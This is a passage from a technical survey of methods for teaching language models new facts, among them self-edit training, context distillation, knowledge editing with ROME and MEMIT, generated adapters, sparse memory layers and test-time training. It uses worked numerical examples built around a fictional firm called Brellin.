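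SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1's material is much less certain. It was only 0.7 points for one passage, and GPT-4.1's material did better in later results with more passages. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) quotes results from the SEAL project in which all the weights were trained. With 200 passages, SEAL scored 58.2% and GPT-4.1's implications scored 59.4%. With 2,067 passages, the scores were 46.4% and 49.2%. SEAL seems to have taught a model with 7 billion weights to write study material about as useful as GPT-4.1's.

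#### Cost and the need for questions

Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires training and testing an updated model. Two rounds with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage require 500 tests, which take roughly four to six hours if they run one after another. This time is spent training the model that writes the self-edits, which can then handle new passages without the outer loop.

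The outer loop also needs questions with known answers for every training passage, which SQuAD includes but a company's memos do not. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage. A mistake in those questions would affect the reward, and the model could learn to write material that supports the mistake.

SEAL doesn't solve forgetting either, as accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell when Zweiger and colleagues trained one model on a series of them.

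### Letting the model choose its own templates

SEAL still relies on a template, the instruction that tells the model what form its study material should take. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (January 2026), Cheong, Cong and colleagues let a Qwen3-8B model write the template and choose training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. They tried this both without a record of earlier attempts and with the model able to see the two best and two worst templates so far.

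They compared these with two of SEAL's templates, "Implications" and "Rewrite", which asks for the passage in several different wordings. These are the scores on 200 test passages:

| Template | Before the outer loop | Best score | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL's "Implications" | 20.3% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| SEAL's "Rewrite" | 50.3% | 50.3% | 40.7% |
| The model's own, without a record | 26.3% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
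| The model's own, with a record | 4.4% | 45.1% | 36.5% |

The 4.4% came from a learning rate so high that it badly damaged the model. The record helped the model recover from this mistake, but it also narrowed the search. By the last rounds, the five templates in each round were almost identical. Most combined paraphrases with implications, much like the best two templates the researchers had put in the record at the start.

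Without a record, the model converged on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes. A person might find a line such as "a glimp is like a hiccup in a river" memorable, but it leaves out most of the information needed to answer questions about the notice.

Surprisingly, the "Rewrite" prompt worked best before any reward training and then got steadily worse. Its rewrites became shorter over the rounds, and Cheong and colleagues suspect that the model learned to leave things out because that was safer. Their experiment differed from MIT's in that they used a reasoning model, left the original passage out of the training data and kept SEAL's settings, which were meant for an older model. Even so, the choice between two simple prompts made a 30-point difference at the start, far more than SEAL's outer loop gained in either study.

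### Facts without the skill to use them

Better training text may not be enough if the model can't use what it has learned. In a paper at the 2026 Association for Computational Linguistics conference, Tang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning adds facts without reliably teaching the model to use them. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model had to download an Instagram post. It correctly recalled the name of the tool it needed, but the account was private and the tool returned an error. The model then tried to use tools that did not exist.

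Reinforcement learning can teach a model to handle such situations, but repeating it for every new document would be slow. Tang and colleagues do it once, on other material, and transfer the result:

1. They fine-tune a model on a set of source documents.
2. They apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers about those documents.
3. They subtract the weights after the first step from the weights after the second. The difference is the skill vector.
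4. They fine-tune the original model on the new documents and add the skill vector to its weights.

In symbols,

v = θ(source, after reinforcement learning) − θ(source, after fine-tuning)

θ(final) = θ(new documents, after fine-tuning) + λv

with λ set to 1 in all the experiments. To make the vector less dependent on particular documents, they repeat the first three steps on a second set, starting the reinforcement learning with the vector from the first.

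For Brellin, this would mean collecting old memos with questions and answers, training the vector on them, and adding it to the model after each round of fine-tuning on a new notice. The new notice would not need questions prepared in advance.

On single SQuAD passages, adding the vector to a model trained with its own implications raised accuracy from 39.7% to 56.9%, nearly ten points above SEAL. On LooGLE, a set of much longer documents, accuracy rose from 30.1% to 38.1%. In a test of tool use, a vector trained only on movie-related tools raised the average success rate in 20 other categories from 21.9% to 32.2%.

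Tang and colleagues explain the transfer by comparing the directions in which the two kinds of training change the weights. The directions were almost at right angles, which suggests that adding one change should interfere little with the other. This is weak evidence by itself, because random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. The finding that two separate rounds of fine-tuning changed the weights in clearly related directions is more informative.

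On ten LooGLE documents, adding the vector after fine-tuning scored 44.6%, compared with 36.5% for adding it before. Fine-tuning the source model directly on the new documents scored 30.3%, slightly below the 32.9% of a model without the skill. Reinforcement learning on the new documents scored 46.2%, but took 91 minutes per document on eight A100 chips.

The advantage shrinks with more text. For 200 SQuAD passages, the vector raised accuracy from 50.6% to 58.7%, slightly below the 59.4% from GPT-4.1's implications alone. With 2,067 passages, both methods scored 49.2%. These results show that better data can help about as much as better recall, although Tang and colleagues suggest that the quality of the training data may not be the main obstacle. The experiments used only Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights.

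### Context distillation

A capable model answers most questions about the Brellin notice correctly when the notice is in its context window. Context distillation uses such a model as a teacher. The student, often a copy of the same model, receives the question without the notice, and training adjusts its weights until its output probabilities resemble the teacher's.

A common measure of the difference between the two is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. At one position in an answer it is

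D = Σ s(v) × log(s(v) / t(v)),

where s(v) and t(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after "The head of Brellin is", the student gives "Paul" a probability of 0.9 and "Ines" 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. Then

D = 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.05) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.95) ≈ 2.38.

The divergence is zero when both models give the same probabilities. At each position, the student therefore learns from the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens, while ordinary fine-tuning marks only one token as correct.

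#### Whose answers to train on

In older forms of context distillation, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to predict them. The student is therefore trained only to continue good answers, but when it answers users, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

The alternative is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer without the notice. The teacher then calculates its own probabilities at every position of the student's answer. If the student writes "The head of Brellin is Paul Reiss, who can sign the contract", training lowers the probability of "Paul" at the point where the answer went wrong. It also teaches the student how the teacher would continue after such a mistake. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this can work without a stronger teacher because a model is sometimes better at judging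 a continuation than at producing one unaided.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. In one test, the context was a set of lessons that Qwen3-8B had drawn from working on mathematics problems. In another, it was a prompt that improved Llama 3.1 8B's answers to medical questions.

| | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
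| No context | 75.0% | 68.4% |
| Context in the prompt | 77.6% | 72.2% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 78.5% | 75.2% |
| Distillation on the student's answers | 79.7% | 76.7% |

Both students did better without the context than the original model did with it. But the contexts contained advice and instructions, not new facts. Learning that Okoye runs Brellin is a different task because the student can't infer that fact on its own.

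### Self-distillation on new facts

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested on-policy distillation on facts that a model could not have known. They collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025 and generated questions and answers about them. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, predates the events. In their method, self-distillation fine-tuning, the teacher has extra material in its context window, and the teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

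The researchers asked direct questions about the disasters and indirect ones, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025. Strict grading required every detail to be right, while lenient grading accepted incomplete answers that contained no errors.

| Method | Direct questions, strict | Direct questions, lenient | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
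| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Self-distillation fine-tuning | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Retrieval that always finds the right article | 91% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the improvement over continued pretraining came from turning the articles into questions and answers. Self-distillation then added 9 points on direct questions and 18 on indirect ones, which suggests that it made the facts easier to use in new situations. It nearly matched a version of retrieval that did not have to search for the article. The model learned all the articles in one batch, so the experiment does not cover facts that arrive one after another, which O'Neill and colleagues tested.

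In a separate test with tools, Shenfeld and colleagues kept the same teacher but trained the student on the teacher's answers. This worked better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than training on the student's own answers.

They also found that the divergence worked best with the teacher's and student's probabilities swapped. This may be particularly important for new facts. The formula above weights each token by the student's probability, so if the student gives "Ines" almost no chance, training does very little to raise it. After the swap, "Ines" counts heavily from the start because the weight is the teacher's probability.

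Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes about four times as long, because the student writes answers during training. It also requires a model that can make good use of the extra material. On a set of science questions, a model with 3 billion weights learned less from self-distillation than from fine-tuning, while one with 14 billion learned more.

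The student can also pick up the teacher's habits. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the student sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. They largely prevented this by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer in training, which they describe as a workaround.

### When self-distillation makes a model worse

A teacher model that is given the solution can answer without hesitating, so a student trained to copy it may stop checking its own work. Kaur, Ri and colleagues found this problem in models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer (*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, July 2026). They trained five such models on mathematics problems, with the full solution in the teacher's context window, and tested them on competition problems without it. All five got worse, and the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 37.2%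 to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%.

The extra material seems to be the cause. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose to 39.2% when it learned from a larger teacher that was not given the solutions, but fell to 35.0% when the same kind of teacher was given them. Giving the teacher only the final answer hurt accuracy less than giving it the full solution.

Kaur and colleagues traced the effect to words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", which often come just before a model reconsiders a step. The teacher's probabilities encouraged the student to write these words without the solution but discouraged it with the solution. The trained models wrote fewer of them and produced shorter reasoning, so they benefited less from longer thinking.

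Shenfeld and colleagues got a very different result with another reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think. Self-distillation raised its accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 23.5%. Answer length may help reconcile the two studies. The medical answers averaged a little over 4,000 tokens, and Kaur and colleagues found that their trained models matched or outperformed the originals at limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The losses appeared mainly at limits of 32,000 tokens and above.

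Kaur and colleagues did not test new facts. A question such as "Who runs Brellin?" needs little deliberation, so a model might learn the answer easily and still become worse at long proofs. Turning off long reasoning during training may prevent this decline. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was 59.1% before training, 59.0% after training with reasoning off, and 53.2% after training with it on.

Putting the original text back in the prompt can make a distilled model less accurate. *When Context Returns* (2026) tested students in 14 combinations of model and task after on-policy distillation. In eight of them, the student did well without the context but became less accurate when it was put back. Distillation trains the student only to answer without the context, so the loss doesn't keep its answers correct when the context is present. The contexts in that study were instructions, hints and descriptions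 of games, and the result may not apply to facts. Yang and Han found that models trained on synthetic documents still gained from retrieval. Even so, a developer who distils the Brellin notice into a model should also test the model with the notice in the prompt.

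## Editing single facts and adding parts that stay writable

When a model trains on rewritten text or a teacher's answers, gradient steps determine which weights store the fact about Okoye. In a knowledge edit, a developer instead picks a matrix inside the model and calculates a change to it that should alter one fact. The two best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, date from 2022 and break down when developers use them repeatedly. Much of the newer work keeps the original weights fixed, or nearly so, and adds a separate place to store new material.

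### A layer as a store of keys and values

Alongside attention, each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. It multiplies the token's numbers by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat W as a key-value store. The input is a key, k, that represents the subject of the text, and the output, v = Wk, is a value that carries information about that subject. In the text "Brellin is run by", the value at the last token of "Brellin" would help later layers produce "Paul Reiss".

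Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements to find out where it recalls facts. They added noise to the embeddings of each subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the original activations at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring them at the last token of the name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring just the feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs, so they chose to edit a feed-forward matrix in the middle of the model.

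### The rank-one edit

Suppose k is the key for Brellin and v is a value that would make the model answer "Ines Okoye". The edited matrix W′ has to satisfy W′k = v, but many matrices do. The simplest choice also leaves the output unchanged for every input at right angles to k. If Δ is the matrix to add, then

Δk = v − Wk, and Δx = 0 whenever kᵀx = 0.

Here kᵀx means multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position and adding up the products. Any input x consists of a multiple of k, namely (kᵀx / kᵀk)k, plus a remainder at right angles to k. Since Δ turns the remainder into zero,

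Δx = (v − Wk)(kᵀx) / (kᵀk).

This is true for every x, which gives the edit:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row. It has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter, but the developer computes it directly.

Real keys have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The first number of the output counts towards "Paul Reiss" and the second towards "Ines Okoye". W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), the key for Brellin is (1, 1), and the desired value is (0, 3).

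1. The old output, Wk, is (2, 1), which favours Reiss.
2. The error, v − Wk, is (−2, 2).
3. kᵀk is 1 + 1 = 2.
4. The added matrix is the column (−2, 2) times the row (1, 1), divided by 2. Its rows are (−1, −1) and (1, 1).
5. W′ therefore has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 2).

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| Brellin: (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 3) |
| A firm with a key at right angles: (1, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
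| A similar firm that Reiss still runs: (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

The edit works for Brellin and doesn't affect the second firm. But the third firm's key overlaps with Brellin's, so half of the change also applies to the third firm, and the model no longer gives a clear answer about whether Reiss or Okoye runs that firm.

### What ROME and MEMIT add

ROME, short for rank-one model editing, reduces this interference by taking into account which keys the model already uses:

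W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Meng and colleagues estimate C from the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. C measures how heavily those keys use each direction, and the edit has less effect along the directions they use most. In the example, if C had the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), the output for Brellin would still become (0, 3), but the similar firm's would be (1.6, 0.4), which clearly favours Reiss. However, the output for (1, −1) would now change as well.

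To find k, ROME puts each of 50 short random texts before "Brellin", records the key at the name's last token, and averages the keys. To find v, it uses gradient descent to search for a value that makes "Ines Okoye" likely after "Brellin is run by". The search also tries to preserve what the model predicts after "Brellin is a", so that it still treats Brellin as a firm. In tests on GPT-2 XL, the share of facts for which the model gave the desired answer rose from 22.2% to 99.8%.

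MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced, inserts many facts at once. It puts the new keys side by side in a matrix K and the corresponding errors in a matrix R, and computes

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new key to produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error. MEMIT's scaling of C sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights).

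After MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch, the model answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of paraphrased ones correctly. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. ROME had to make the edits one at a time, and afterward the model answered only 21.0% of the edited questions correctly and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

### Thousands of updates in a row

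New facts about the world arrive over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to make individual edits to GPT-J and found that they increasingly disturbed other facts in the model.

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built a much larger test, WikiBigEdit, from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. They compared snapshots of the database from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 questions with answers. They then tried several ways of giving these updates to five models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

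ROME and MEMIT ruined the model within the first few hundred updates. WISE, a method that keeps edited copies of weight matrices and chooses between them for each question, avoided the collapse but gradually lost what it had learned, and its accuracy was back to where it had started within 10,000 updates. The two-number example suggests that direct edits fail because every edit slightly changes the output for overlapping keys, and those errors accumulate.

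Retrieval was nearly three times as accurate as the editing methods on the updated facts. That comparison overstates its advantage, because the store contained the exact test questions. Rewording the questions is a fairer test, and retrieval still answered 78.6% of those correctly. It took at most twice as long to answer. It was weak on questions that combine two updated facts, because the search found both facts only 10% of the time. Accuracy on reworded questions about older updates also declined as the store filled up.

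Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA also matched or beat the editing methods without slowing the model down. It worked well for about 100,000 updates and then deteriorated. When Thede and colleagues blended each new adapter with the previous ones, the model kept learning new facts through all half a million updates.

Newer editing methods last longer. *MEMOIR* (2025), a method designed to overwrite as little as possible, reports these scores for a Llama-3 model after 15,000 edits, on a scale from 0 to 1:

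| Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

MEMIT scored zero on all three by 7,000 edits. GRACE answered almost every edited question but usually failed when the wording changed. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable results over 500,000 WikiBigEdit updates and 2 million updates from its own benchmark, so not every method that calculates its edits collapses after a few hundred updates, as ROME and MEMIT do.

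Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) combine editing with retrieval in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*. Their method retrieves the new fact, puts it in the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer while the model writes. For Brellin, the prompt would contain the notice, and the software would make "Paul" less likely. The method outperformed earlier ones on three benchmarks for long series of edits.

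### Whether an edit replaces the old fact

An edited model that answers "Ines Okoye" may still hold the information that Reiss runs Brellin. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested this by setting some of the edited weights to zero. The researchers trained a single mask, a list of positions in the matrix to set to zero, on 3,000 edits. The training rewarded masks that made the original answer more likely than the new one, removed few weights and otherwise kept the model's behavior close to the original. The researchers then applied the mask to edits of facts it had not been trained on.

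| Method and model | Weights set to zero in the edited layer | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% |

The study summarises this as removing "typically under 10%" of the edited weights and reversing over 70% of unseen edits. Both figures hold for MEMIT, but ROME required removing 10% or more of the edited weights, and on Qwen it also reversed no more than 70% of unseen edits. An edit counts as reversed if the old answer becomes more likely than the new one. The model's top answer matched the original somewhat less often, for 60% to 78% of unseen edits.

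The old answers must have come from information still in the model, because the mask contains only zeros and ones and was not trained on those facts. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer produced a signal about 35 times as strong as normal, and attention in later layers concentrated on it. The mask removed the excess. With the mask in place during a ROME edit, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

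They examined this mechanism in only two of the three models, and it was weaker in Llama. The mask also affected how well the models predicted ordinary text. It improved GPT-2 XL's predictions after a ROME edit, which had damaged the model, but made Llama's worse after MEMIT edits. Even so, the reversals are good evidence that a correct answer about Okoye doesn't prove that Reiss is gone. Holmov and colleagues think suppression also explains why edits often don't carry over to facts that follow from the new one.

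### Networks that turn a document into an adapter

Context distillation can put a document into an adapter, but it requires a new round of training for every document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to produce the adapter directly. Researchers call a network that outputs another network's weights a hypernetwork. At Brellin, it would work as follows:

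1. The unmodified language model reads the notice, and software records the internal numbers for every token at every layer.
2. For each layer, the hypernetwork uses attention to condense these numbers into a fixed number of vectors, however long the text is.
3. It converts each vector into one row of A and one column of B, the two matrices of a LoRA adapter.
4. Software attaches the adapter, and the model answers questions without the notice.

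The hypernetwork learns this from many documents with questions. If H(c) is the adapter that it produces for document c, training minimises the average divergence between

p(answer | question, c; θ) and p(answer | question; θ + H(c)),

where θ stands for the model's fixed weights. This is the objective of context distillation, but the training adjusts one hypernetwork for all documents instead of one adapter for each. Charakorn and colleagues used about 3.2 million texts. For long documents, the hypernetwork produces an adapter for each part and joins them, so the rank grows with the length.

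On SQuAD, a Gemma model with 2 billion weights using Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the score it achieved with the passage in its prompt. Doc-to-LoRA produced each adapter in less than a second. Ordinary context distillation scored lower and took more than 100 seconds per passage because it had to generate questions first. The researchers expect context distillation to overtake Doc-to-LoRA with hundreds or thousands of questions per passage, but it would take much longer.

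The results for long documents are uneven. A version of the network trained on texts of at most 256 tokens could store a four-digit number hidden in 40,000 tokens almost perfectly. On real questions, it reached about 85% of the full-text score on one benchmark but only around 50% on two others.

The adapter can also harm answers to unrelated questions. When Charakorn and colleagues turned the sentence "You are a useful assistant" into an adapter and asked the model SQuAD questions without the passages, its score fell from 0.201 to 0.096. The hypernetwork was trained only on questions about the document it was given, and they suspect that it learned to treat every question as one about that document. An adapter for the Brellin notice might therefore make the model worse at questions about France.

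Other versions change how the adapter is made. *SHINE* (2026) first trains its hypernetwork to reproduce texts, then to answer questions about them. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the weights for all layers together, while Doc-to-LoRA generates them independently for each layer.

#### Scaling up to 284 billion weights

The largest model tested with this approach is DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. In *Internalizer*, a report from the company Interval, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) saved compute by first training most of the hypernetwork on five models with 1 to 3 billion weights. They then gave it new input and output layers to fit the large model and trained the whole hypernetwork further. This last stage took about three days on 64 H200 chips.

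Given only an adapter and the instruction to reproduce the document, the model predicted 84.9% of the tokens correctly for documents of up to 4,096 tokens, compared with 63.4% for the original model without an adapter. At 8,192 tokens, twice the length of the longest training documents, the advantage almost disappeared. At 16,384 tokens, accuracy dropped to between 22% and 25%, far below the original model's.

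The test measured an easy form of recitation, in which the model always received the correct preceding tokens before it predicted the next one. Devine and colleagues plan to train the network on questions next.

The adapters are also large compared with the text. For a 4,096-token document, Internalizer produces an adapter of rank 144. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that adapter contains about 1.2 million numbers, 7% as many as the matrix itself, and the model has several such adapters in every layer.

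### A large memory with small updates

A memory layer replaces a feed-forward network with an explicit table of slots, each with a key and a value learned in training. For each token, the layer finds the slots whose keys best match the numbers that represent the token, and outputs a weighted sum of their values. The table can be huge because the model uses only a tiny part of it for each token.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues built a model with 1.3 billion weights and one memory layer of a million slots. For each token, the model runs four separate searches of this layer and retrieves 32 slots in each. To add a fact, the researchers train only the values of a few slots and freeze everything else.

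The difficulty is choosing the slots. Some of those that a sentence activates help with grammar or general knowledge, and changing them would damage other abilities. Lin and colleagues therefore favour slots that the new text uses often and ordinary text seldom uses:

score = (share of the new text's lookups that go to the slot) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1)),

where N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a comparison sample and n is the number of those that use the slot. Suppose N is 1,000. A slot that receives 2% of the lookups for the Brellin notice and occurs in nine ordinary batches scores 0.02 × log(1,001 / 10), or about 0.09. One that receives 5% of the lookups but occurs in every ordinary batch scores 0.05 × log 1, which is zero, so it stays fixed.

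The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts one at a time, with a batch of paraphrases for each fact, and changed only 500 slots per batch. That is 0.05% of the table. They then measured how much the model's score fell on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions:

| Method | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Training all weights | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory | 11% |

Sparse memory learned the new facts at least as well as the other methods. In a second experiment, with 1,824 passages from Wikipedia and 10,000 slots per batch, it again matched them on the new material and forgot less. Part of its advantage came from using a different optimizer, but it still forgot less when all three methods used the same one.

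The memory layer alone was not enough to limit forgetting. The model forgot more when Lin and colleagues trained every slot that the new text used, which supports their way of choosing slots. However, the model was small by current standards, and a thousand facts is far fewer than the half million in WikiBigEdit.

Most existing models also lack a memory layer. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feed-forward networks with memory layers in a Qwen model with half a billion weights. This damaged the model at first, so they had to train the new layers on general conversations before teaching it anything new. The model then learned new facts quickly and with little forgetting. Another rule for choosing which memory slots to update reduced forgetting on one dataset but slightly increased it on another, so the best rule may depend on the material.

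### Layers that learn while the model reads

In test-time training, some of a model's weights change as it processes a text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) explains the idea with next-token prediction. After each token, the model takes a gradient step on the next-token loss before it continues:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇loss_t(W_(t−1)).

Here η is the step size. The weights W_t, often called fast weights, serve as a memory of the text so far. The model's other weights stay fixed during reading, but they were trained earlier to use the fast weights well.

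This has a close connection to ROME. If the loss is half the squared error between Wk and v, one gradient step gives

W′ = W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ.

This is exactly the simple rank-one edit when η = 1/(kᵀk). A smaller step moves the output only part of the way. In the Brellin example, a step of 0.1 changes the output from (2, 1) to (1.6, 1.4), which still favours Reiss. A second step on the same key and value gives (1.28, 1.72), which favours Okoye. Some recent designs are even more similar. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes In-Place TTT, which makes rank-one changes to a model's existing feed-forward matrices.

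Tests of the end-to-end method used models with up to 3 billion weights and texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Its predictions improved with longer text about as much as those of a model with full attention, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. But it was much worse at finding a specific detail in a long text, which is a serious weakness for learning a name such as "Ines Okoye" that may occur only once.

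Google's Titans, from 2025, uses a small neural network as its memory. It changes this memory more when text is surprising and lets older content fade. Google tested versions with up to 760 million weights, some on more than 2 million tokens. Nested learning, a later proposal from Google, divides a model into parts that update at different rates, from constantly to rarely. Its test model, Hope, had up to 1.3 billion weights.

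A layer that only learns to predict the next few tokens may not keep the information needed to answer a later question. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) adds questions about earlier text during training, so that the permanent weights learn to form a more useful memory. It also explains that the fast weights belong to one sequence. Unless software saves them, a model that has read the Brellin notice loses that information when the conversation ends.

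### Cost, capacity and removal

The table compares the designs by what it takes to add a document, how much they can hold, and whether a developer can remove an addition.

| Design | Work for a new document | Capacity | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME and MEMIT | Extract the facts and calculate an edit for each one or for a batch | 10,000 facts in one batch, but only a few hundred separate updates | Subtract the added matrix, if the developer saved it |
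| Generated adapter | One pass through the model and the hypernetwork, under a second for a small model | Up to about 4,000 tokens per adapter in the largest test | Detach the adapter |
| Sparse memory | Write paraphrases and train a few slots | A million slots, tested with 1,000 facts | Restore the old values, if no later update has changed the same slots |
| Test-time training | Gradient steps during reading | A fixed number of fast weights, whatever the length of the text | Discard the fast weights, along with everything else learned from that text |

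Adapters are the easiest to remove because the original weights never change. With ROME, subtracting the matrix it added restores the original weights after a single edit. After a series of edits, subtracting the matrix for an earlier edit removes it less cleanly, because ROME calculated the later edits with that one in place. An outsider may also be able to find an edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the rank-one form of ROME's changes can reveal which layer someone has edited.

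If each document has its own adapter, a firm with 10,000 memos would have 10,000 adapters. Software would have to choose the right ones for each question, which brings back the search problems of retrieval. Attaching all of them would be slow, and each could interfere with unrelated answers. *Latent Merger* (2026) tries to combine several documents in one adapter by merging the hypernetwork's internal representations before they become weights, which works better than merging the finished adapters. But removing a document then means rebuilding the shared adapter from the remaining ones.

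A model with sparse memory doesn't have to choose between adapters, because every question can reach every memory slot. Sparse memory seems the most promising of these designs for facts that should stay in a model for years, but it has been tested on much smaller models and far fewer facts than retrieval has.

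## Forgetting what was known before

Training a model on the Brellin notice can damage its general knowledge, its ability to follow instructions and its memory of the notices it learned last month. McCloskey and Cohen drew attention to this problem in 1989, in neural networks far smaller than today's, and researchers still call it catastrophic forgetting.

### Four reasons an old answer disappears

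A model can stop giving an answer because the knowledge is gone, but there are other possible reasons, and one of them is desirable.

| What has happened | Example after training on the Brellin notice | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Erased knowledge | The model no longer knows who runs a firm from last month's notices | No prompt or brief retraining brings the answer back |
| Lost access | The model answers "Ines Okoye" for every firm, though its weights still hold the other names | A different prompt, or brief training on other old examples, brings the answer back |
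| Lost ability to learn | The model keeps its old facts but learns little from next month's notices | The same training produces smaller gains than before |
| Proper replacement | The model no longer names Paul Reiss as the current head | The old answer disappears only where it is out of date |

A test that counts every changed answer as forgetting would penalise the model for learning that Okoye now runs Brellin. Testers can avoid this by excluding outdated facts or by adding a date to the question, for example by asking who ran Brellin in the February before the change.

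A model can appear to have lost knowledge that it still holds but can no longer access. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's performance on one task dropped within the first 150 steps of training on a second. The researchers then tried to recover the first task from copies of the model saved during that training. Recovered accuracy stayed near 100% for those 150 steps and was still 96% at the end of the second task, so nearly all the knowledge had survived. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) concludes that accuracy measured at a single point in training cannot show whether knowledge has been erased or is only hidden. A user gets a wrong answer in both cases, but hidden knowledge is much easier to restore.

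### Why one update disturbs another

Interference happens because the same weights support many different outputs. Suppose a model has finished training on old text, so its loss on that text is close to a minimum. If an update changes weight i by a small amount dᵢ, the old loss rises by roughly

rise ≈ ½ Σ hᵢdᵢ²,

where hᵢ measures how sharply the old loss curves along that weight. The formula ignores interactions between weights. Now take two weights with curvatures of 8 and 0.02, and suppose that changing either by 0.1 would teach the model about Okoye equally well. Changing the first raises the old loss by 0.04, while changing the second raises it by only 0.0001. Ordinary training has no reason to prefer the second, because the loss on the Brellin notice contains no information about the old text.

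Training can also damage a model's ability to predict words that are missing from the new text. At every position, the next-token loss makes the correct token more likely and all the others less likely. If a developer trains a model on Brellin memos that never mention penicillin, each step slightly lowers the probability of "penicillin" and no step raises it. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by a measure of its recent size, so even tiny gradients produce full-sized steps if they are consistent.

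*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traced much of the forgetting to this effect. The researchers froze different parts of several models and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new text. Output embeddings are the rows of the final matrix, which converts the model's computation into token probabilities. A small change to the optimizer removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven setups without reducing how much the model learned. Repairing the affected rows after training recovered less than 5%.

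### Replay

Replay gives the training process the information it lacks by mixing old data with the new. The total loss becomes

L = L(new text) + λL(replay text),

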